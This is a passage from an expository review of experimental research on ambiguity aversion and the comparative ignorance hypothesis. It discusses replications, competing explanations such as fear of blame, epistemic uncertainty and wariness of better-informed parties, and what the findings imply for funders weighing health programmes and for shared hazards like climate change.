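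The unfamiliar bet accounted for most of this increase. The price of the Zagazig tickets fell from R$45.16 to R$26.85 when they came after the Brasília tickets, while the price of the Brasília tickets rose by only R$2.56 when they came second. In the urn experiments, comparison mainly raised the price of the clear bet. Ferreira and Resende suggest that people are surer of how much they know about a familiar event, which makes their judgment of their own knowledge harder to change. This could explain the weather bets, but not why the price of a 50–50 urn changes so much.

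All these experiments measure individual prices, but in a market people trade with others who may feel differently about ambiguity. *Ambiguity in Individual Choice and Market Environments* reports support for the hypothesis in an experimental asset market too.

### Could any result refute the hypothesis?

Fox and Weber knew of Chow and Sarin's results but did not think they refuted the hypothesis. Like Fox and Tversky, they treated comparison as a state of mind that can arise unprompted. This is psychologically reasonable, since a student asked about the weather in Zagazig can notice how little they know about Egypt without also being asked about Brasília.

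However, if researchers can explain any gap by saying that people made a comparison privately, then no gap found when bets are judged in isolation can count against the stronger claim. It would also be inconsistent to dismiss such a gap but accept a missing gap, found by the same procedure, as evidence that people were not comparing. Arlo Costa and Helzner anticipated a version of this problem, the objection that a single bet involving two urns is already a comparison. They designed their later experiments to avoid it, but even there the option of receiving nothing could serve as a clear alternative.

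The defence also weakens Fox and Tversky's warning that standard theories exaggerate ambiguity aversion where people consider one option at a time. If people readily make the missing comparison themselves, there may still be plenty of ambiguity aversion in those settings.

The hypothesis can still be tested if researchers measure or manipulate comparison separately from the prices. Fox and Weber's design does this by fixing in advance which earlier question should raise the price of a later bet. If large experiments of this kind repeatedly found no effect, that would seriously weaken the weaker claim. To test the stronger claim, researchers could ask people who had priced a single bet whether they had thought of a clearer one. If those who said no still showed a gap of the usual size, that would be strong evidence against the claim, although people may not notice or remember every comparison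 they make. Such an experiment should also let people choose their colour, assign them to conditions individually and use groups of several hundred.

There appears to be no large preregistered replication of the 1995 studies, and no direct test from 2023 to 2026. In *Reducing ambiguity in the psychological understanding of ambiguity avoidance*, Chambers (2022) endorsed Yiu and Feldman's replication plan, which reviewers had approved before any data existed, but the plan repeats the 1986 experiments by Curley, Yates and Abrams rather than the 1995 studies. Fox and colleagues preregistered their 2021 experiments, which test a related account.

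The most relevant recent evidence comes from *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026), which analysed experiments where people divided a budget among three assets, each of which paid out in one of three possible states. One group knew that each state had a one-in-three chance. The other group, of 154 people, knew this about only one state. Expected utility theory described both groups' choices about equally well, and ambiguity aversion was mild on average. People differed a great deal, with a model that included ambiguity attitudes fitting better for 43% of the 154 and a model with a single set of probabilities fitting better for 45%. The experiments did not test comparative ignorance directly, because the people facing unknown odds always had a state with known odds in view, as in Ellsberg's three-colour problem.

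## Why would comparison matter, and what follows for risks that are hard to quantify?

The pricing experiments suggest that comparison changes how people value vague bets, but they do not show why. The reason matters in practice because only some motives for avoiding ambiguity are sensible. People may fear blame for betting in ignorance, dislike uncertainty that someone could resolve, or be wary of others who know more.

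### Fear of blame

Fear of blame should matter more when people see both a 50–50 urn and an unknown urn, because anyone who bets on the unknown urn and loses has turned down a bet that would have been easier to defend. People who see only the unknown urn have no other bet to turn down. This idea builds on the competence hypothesis, which also relies on credit and blame.

In *Psychological sources of ambiguity avoidance*, Curley, Yates and Abrams (1986) tested six explanations for ambiguity aversion in five experiments. According to Chambers, these included a suspicion that the vague option is biased against the chooser, a general dislike of uncertainty, and a fear of judging oneself harshly later. Only the expectation that other people would evaluate the decision affected what participants chose.

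Fox and colleagues cite a later experiment by Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker (2008) that made blame almost impossible. As Chen (2024) explains in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, the prizes were two DVDs, and participants kept secret which one they preferred, so observers could not tell whether they had won the one they wanted. Ambiguity aversion shrank or disappeared.

The replication plan that Chambers endorsed led to Yiu (2022), a master's thesis that repeated *Curley, Yates & Abram, 1986* with 804 online participants after exclusions. Yiu found large effects of evaluation by others (1.41 standard deviations) and anticipated regret (1.43), and also found support for suspicion of a biased bag. The replication therefore supports the blame explanation, but it also supports regret and suspicion as explanations, neither of which had affected choices in 1986.

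The finding on suspicion is hard to interpret. In Yiu and Feldman's *Reply to decision letter #175*, a reviewer, Hayley Jach, objects to telling participants that the unknown bag was probably biased against them. Anyone who believes that has a good reason to avoid the bag, whatever they think of ambiguity. The planned questionnaire also asked how justifiable a choice would be to others. These ratings show what people expect others to approve of, which is weaker evidence than a change in their own choices.

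Fear of blame from others also cannot easily explain why Fox and Tversky's participants were less willing to bet after hearing about better-informed people, even without an audience. The participants may have been anticipating their own regret, but that explanation would fit Yiu's results better than it fits those of Curley and colleagues.

### Uncertainty that someone could resolve

Fox and colleagues argue that feeling ignorant puts people off a bet only to the extent that they see the uncertainty as epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge that someone could have. Aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, makes a bet more attractive to people who feel ignorant, because they can still get lucky. To test this, Fox and colleagues added a third bet to Ellsberg's two. In each bet, the participant picks red or black and wins if the colour is right:

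- **Clear draw:** one chip drawn from a bag of 50 red and 50 black.
- **Vague draw:** one chip drawn from a bag of 101 in unknown proportion.
- **Majority bet:** the commoner colour in that second bag.

Suppose the second bag holds 60 red chips and 41 black. Someone who picked black is certain to lose the majority bet but still has a 41% chance of winning the vague draw. If neither colour seems more likely beforehand, both bets offer an even chance overall, but the majority bet depends more on the mix of chips, which the bettor does not know.

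Of 200 people recruited online, 113 preferred the clear draw to both alternatives, and 65% of those 113 preferred the vague draw to the majority bet. In a second experiment with 567 German students, some of whom played for a €50 gift card, 315 preferred the clear draw to both alternatives, and 56% of those 315 preferred the vague draw to the majority bet.

Fox and colleagues argue that most leading theories of ambiguity aversion, including maxmin, cannot explain this preference. But whether maxmin can explain it depends on how one applies the theory. If a person thinks the share of red is between 30% and 70%, the worst chance of winning is 30% for the vague draw and zero for the majority bet. Maxmin would then favour the vague draw too.

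Their trivia experiments are harder to explain away. After answering a geography question, 132 students chose between winning €100 if they were right and a second option, which gave a 90% chance of €100 if they were right and a 10% chance if they were wrong. For a student whose probability of being right is *p*, the second option wins with probability:

0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*

This is lower than *p* whenever *p* is above one half. A student who is 65% sure gives up three percentage points. Yet 46% of the students, who were taking a course on rational decision making, chose the second option (55% of those with a hard question and 36% of those with an easy one).

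Maxmin could still explain that choice if the students thought their chance of being right might be below one half, but it cannot explain the effect of wording that Fox and colleagues found. In an experiment with 404 people and a hypothetical prize, 47% chose the option with the 90% and 10% chances. Only 8% chose it when the same odds were described as a 10% chance that the participant's answer "will be switched". People apparently valued the element of luck only when they could see it as separate from their own answer.

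One result fits the comparative ignorance hypothesis less well. Fox and colleagues asked 721 people in Münster to choose between betting on a football match and betting on which team the bookmakers favoured. Half of them first read that most local people knew the two teams. This lowered how they rated their own knowledge, from 2.68 to 2.31 on a seven-point scale, but did not significantly change their bets. Feeling more ignorant may therefore affect betting less than the hypothesis suggests. However, both bets concerned the same match, so the statement could have made both less attractive without changing which one people chose.

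In all six experiments, Fox and colleagues showed people contrasting options. The researchers suspect that luck would appeal less if people judged each option alone, but they did not test this.

### Caution towards people who know more

Fox and colleagues also cite experiments by Chow and Sarin (2002) about bets on which of two apples contained more seeds. People would pay more to bet before anyone had cut the apples open than after someone had counted the seeds. In both cases, the number of seeds is fixed and the bettor knows equally little. The only difference is that someone else knows the answer in the second case, so the result may reflect caution about better-informed people rather than a dislike of betting on knowable facts.

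Such caution is often wise. Someone selling a used car usually knows more about its faults than the buyer, so the offer to sell at a given price is a reason to be wary. Chen cites work by Stephen Morris showing that a person with a single set of probabilities can reasonably refuse bets against a better-informed party. In Ellsberg's problem, the experimenter usually knows, or could know, what is in the urn. Chen suggests that people apply a good rule of thumb to this problem even though it does not fit.

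To remove this imbalance, Chen let participants fill one another's urns. Each participant sent one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley, to everyone else. They could then bet on a fair coin or on the symbols the others had sent. When 418 people in Zurich made these choices hypothetically, the symbol bets were more popular than the coin in 14 of 16 sessions. They were also more popular in a later version that paid winners €4.

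This may not be a true reversal of ambiguity aversion, because participants had a reason to think that the symbol bets offered better odds. They could choose which symbol to back and guess which one their peers would like. In one paid session, 60% of participants sent the same symbol. Anyone who foresaw this would value a bet on that symbol at €2.40, compared with €2 for the coin. Chen acknowledges that confidence in such a guess could have outweighed a small aversion to ambiguity.

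Oechssler and Roomets (2015), whose work Chen describes, found contrary evidence. They filled an urn by passing balls through a board of nails, which made them bounce unpredictably. The volunteers who hammered in the nails did not know what the board was for. Most participants still avoided the ambiguous bet, at about the usual rate. Chen objects that the instructions stressed unpredictability, which may have encouraged participants to avoid that bet. Caution towards informed parties probably explains some ambiguity aversion, but Chen's experiments do not show that it explains all of it.

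In the 1995 prices, comparison raised the value of the clear bet more than it lowered the value of the vague one. This is the hardest feature of the prices to explain, and none of these explanations accounts for it easily. Fear of blame comes closest, because a bet with known odds is easy to defend and becomes more attractive when the alternative is hard to defend.

### Is the avoidance a mistake?

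Students in Fox and Tversky's study valued a bet on the unknown bag less, on average, when they also saw the 50–50 bag, although seeing it gave them no information about the unknown bag's contents. If the bet is worth the same either way, at least one of the two average prices is wrong, but the difference between them doesn't show which.

Defenders of ambiguity aversion can argue that the comparison improved students' judgment, because those who saw only one bag may have overlooked how little they knew about it. Ellsberg thought reasonable people would stand by their caution after reflection. On this view, explaining the problem more fully should make people more averse to ambiguity.

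Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested the effect of further explanation. Students could win $10 by betting on the color of a ball drawn from one of two boxes. They could bet on white from a box with 49 white balls and 51 red, or on either green or yellow from a box with those two colors in unknown proportion. Some could also let a coin choose between green and yellow, which guarantees a 50% chance of winning, as Raiffa had pointed out. One video explained this argument. A second video gave the counterargument that once the coin has landed, nobody knows the chance of winning. The table shows how many students bet on white.

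| Videos shown | Without the coin option | With the coin option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% |
| Raiffa's argument | 27% | 29% |
| Opposing argument | Not tested | 41% |
| Both | 58% | 23% |

Betting on white is inconsistent with Savage's theory in both columns. Most theories of ambiguity aversion allow it when there is no coin, but not when the coin is available, because the coin gives a known and better chance. After both videos, students' choices moved in the direction these theories favour in each case. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that the theories have some appeal to people who have thought about the problem.

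The evidence for this is mixed. The rise from 45% to 58% could easily be due to chance (*p* = .142), and the share fell to 27% when students saw only Raiffa's argument. The difference between 58% and 23% is highly significant, but Kuzmics and colleagues decided to test it after seeing the data. Without the coin, 17% of students said the videos had made their preferences less clear. All the students knew about both boxes, so the experiment does not show whether people would endorse a discount that appears only when they compare.

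Other studies of reflection disagree. Chen cites a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which 80% of people still avoided ambiguity after receiving advice about Ellsberg's paradox. But Kuzmics and colleagues note that people who choose consistently across problems tend to be neutral towards ambiguity, and that group discussion generally moves choices towards neutrality. *Ambiguity Preferences Are Distinct from Beliefs About Risk* reports that people with more dispersed beliefs were more likely to avoid ambiguous options, which suggests avoidance often reflects imprecise beliefs rather than a basic dislike of uncertainty.

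The evidence does not show that all ambiguity aversion is a mistake. Someone who discounts a vague bet by the same amount whether or not a clear one is present is following a consistent policy, even if it violates Savage's axioms. A discount that depends on whether an irrelevant alternative is present is harder to defend.

### Two programmes with the same expected benefit

Suppose a funder is considering two health programmes. Each will help 1,000 people if it succeeds and nobody if it fails. Trials have measured the first programme's chance of success at 50%. Experts' estimates for the second range from 20% to 80% and average 50%, and the funder has no reason to trust some experts more than others. The expected benefit is the same for both:

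0.5 × 1,000 = 500 people

As with Ellsberg's urns, ordinary risk aversion gives no reason to prefer the first.

Suppose the funder supports any programme expected to help at least 400 people. The second programme passes when reviewed alone, but it may look like guesswork when listed beside the first. If the funder marks it down as steeply as Fox and Tversky's students marked down the unknown bag, to 61% of the clear option, its value falls to 305 people and it fails, although nothing about the programme has changed. If the funder can afford only one programme, choosing the first does not reduce the expected number of people helped while the two are tied. But with the same discount, the funder would still reject the second programme if its average estimate rose to 60%, and would then expect to help 100 fewer people.

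A funder who always judges programmes by their worst estimate would value the second at 200 people even when reviewing it alone. That value may be too cautious, but it doesn't result from seeing the programmes listed together.

There are also good reasons to mark the second programme down, or to delay it:

- **A better-informed counterparty.** Suppose the true chance is either 20% or 80%, and its owner knows which. If the owner would sell the programme only when the chance is 20%, the offer itself reveals that the expected benefit is 200 people.
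- **A biased estimate.** If the experts are advocates whose estimates usually run ten percentage points too high, the average should be 40%, and the expected benefit is 400 people. Once the funder has made this correction, taking off more for vagueness would need a separate reason.
- **Information worth waiting for.** Suppose a pilot study could reveal whether the chance is 20% or 80%, and the two are equally likely. The funder would then choose the second programme if the answer is 80% and the first if it is 20%. The expected benefit is ½ × 800 + ½ × 500 = 650 people, which is 150 more than choosing now. The pilot is worthwhile if its cost and the delay are worth less than that.

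In the last case, vagueness is a reason to investigate the second programme rather than reject it. There is no such reason to investigate the first, because its chance of success is already known.

Scale can matter too. If the funder runs the first programme separately at 100 sites, about 50 will probably succeed. If all 100 sites of the second programme share the same unknown success rate, the number of successes could be near 20 or near 80. A funder who especially wants to avoid a very low number has a reason to prefer the first programme, even though the expected number is the same for both.

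The experiments suggest some practical checks, although these are inferences and have not been tested. The simplest is to estimate each option's chance of success and value before comparing it with the others, preferably with different reviewers for each. If an option's value drops once the options appear together, the reviewers should name the new information or specific concern that justifies the drop. They should also check whether the measured option gained value merely because it looks precise, since that accounted for most of the effect in 1995. Separate review can still fail, because reviewers may make comparisons privately or overlook weak evidence when nothing draws attention to it.

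Another check is to ask about beliefs separately from choices. Go and Anderson (2026), in *What I Disbelieve*, found that Ellsberg's pattern was much weaker when people ranked how strongly they disbelieved each outcome than when they bet. A reviewer who will not bet on the second programme succeeding at even odds could say whether they would bet on it failing at the same odds. If they refuse both, their reluctance does not come from thinking failure is more likely. Reviewers could then ask themselves whether they would decide differently if nobody could blame them for the result.

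### Unlikely losses and shared dangers

These lessons apply to serious hazards only with caution, because the 1995 studies used chances of winning money, mostly at moderate odds, while many hazards are unlikely losses. In *Representing Attitudes Towards Ambiguity in Hilbert Space*, Sozzo (2019) illustrates how the likelihood of a loss can matter, using the example of a patient who may have a serious disease. One doctor gives a definite probability, while others disagree about whether it is higher or lower. If the disease is unlikely, the patient may fear the higher estimates and prefer the definite figure, but if it is likely, the patient may take hope from the lower estimates and prefer the conflicting ones. Sozzo cites two studies of managers, by Viscusi and Chesson and by Ho, Keller and Keltyka, that found similar shifts between avoiding and seeking ambiguity.

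Ambiguity aversion may lead people to pay more to prevent a disaster whose probability is vague, but less for a remedy whose chance of success is vague. The 1995 studies cannot show whether either effect would weaken if people judged the hazard or remedy on its own.

Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments*, studied a shared danger with a representative sample of 1,500 people in Spain. Climate change motivated the design, but participants read about a thief and a safe. Each participant was in a group of five and had €5 in the safe. If the group contributed enough to security, a total of either €5 or €10, it would probably keep the remaining money. Otherwise it would probably lose everything.

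Some participants learned that the two totals were equally likely, and others learned only that one of them would apply. Likewise, some learned that enough security would work nine times in ten, and others that it would work at least eight times in ten. Under maxmin, ambiguity should raise contributions, because people who expect the worst would want to make sure of reaching the higher total, but it made almost no difference. People with full information about the odds contributed €2.75 on average, and those facing both kinds of ambiguity contributed €0.02 more, with a 95% range from about €0.18 less to €0.22 more.

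Brañas-Garza and colleagues conclude that policymakers need not worry much about ambiguity in problems such as climate change, but their experiment is too limited to support this. Each person saw only one version of the game, and the instructions never pointed out that any probabilities were missing. The comparative ignorance hypothesis predicts that ambiguity will have little effect in those conditions. In public debates about climate change, by contrast, people hear experts disagree and can compare uncertain forecasts with better-understood risks.

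The same participants also priced two bets that each paid €2 for a green apple. One was on an urn with five green and five red apples, and the other was on an urn with the two colors in unknown proportion. Although participants evaluated both a clear and a vague bet, the average price gap was only about €0.02. Individual gaps varied widely in both directions, so the small average does not mean that everyone was indifferent to ambiguity. But it is a reason not to assume that a comparison will always produce a large aversion.
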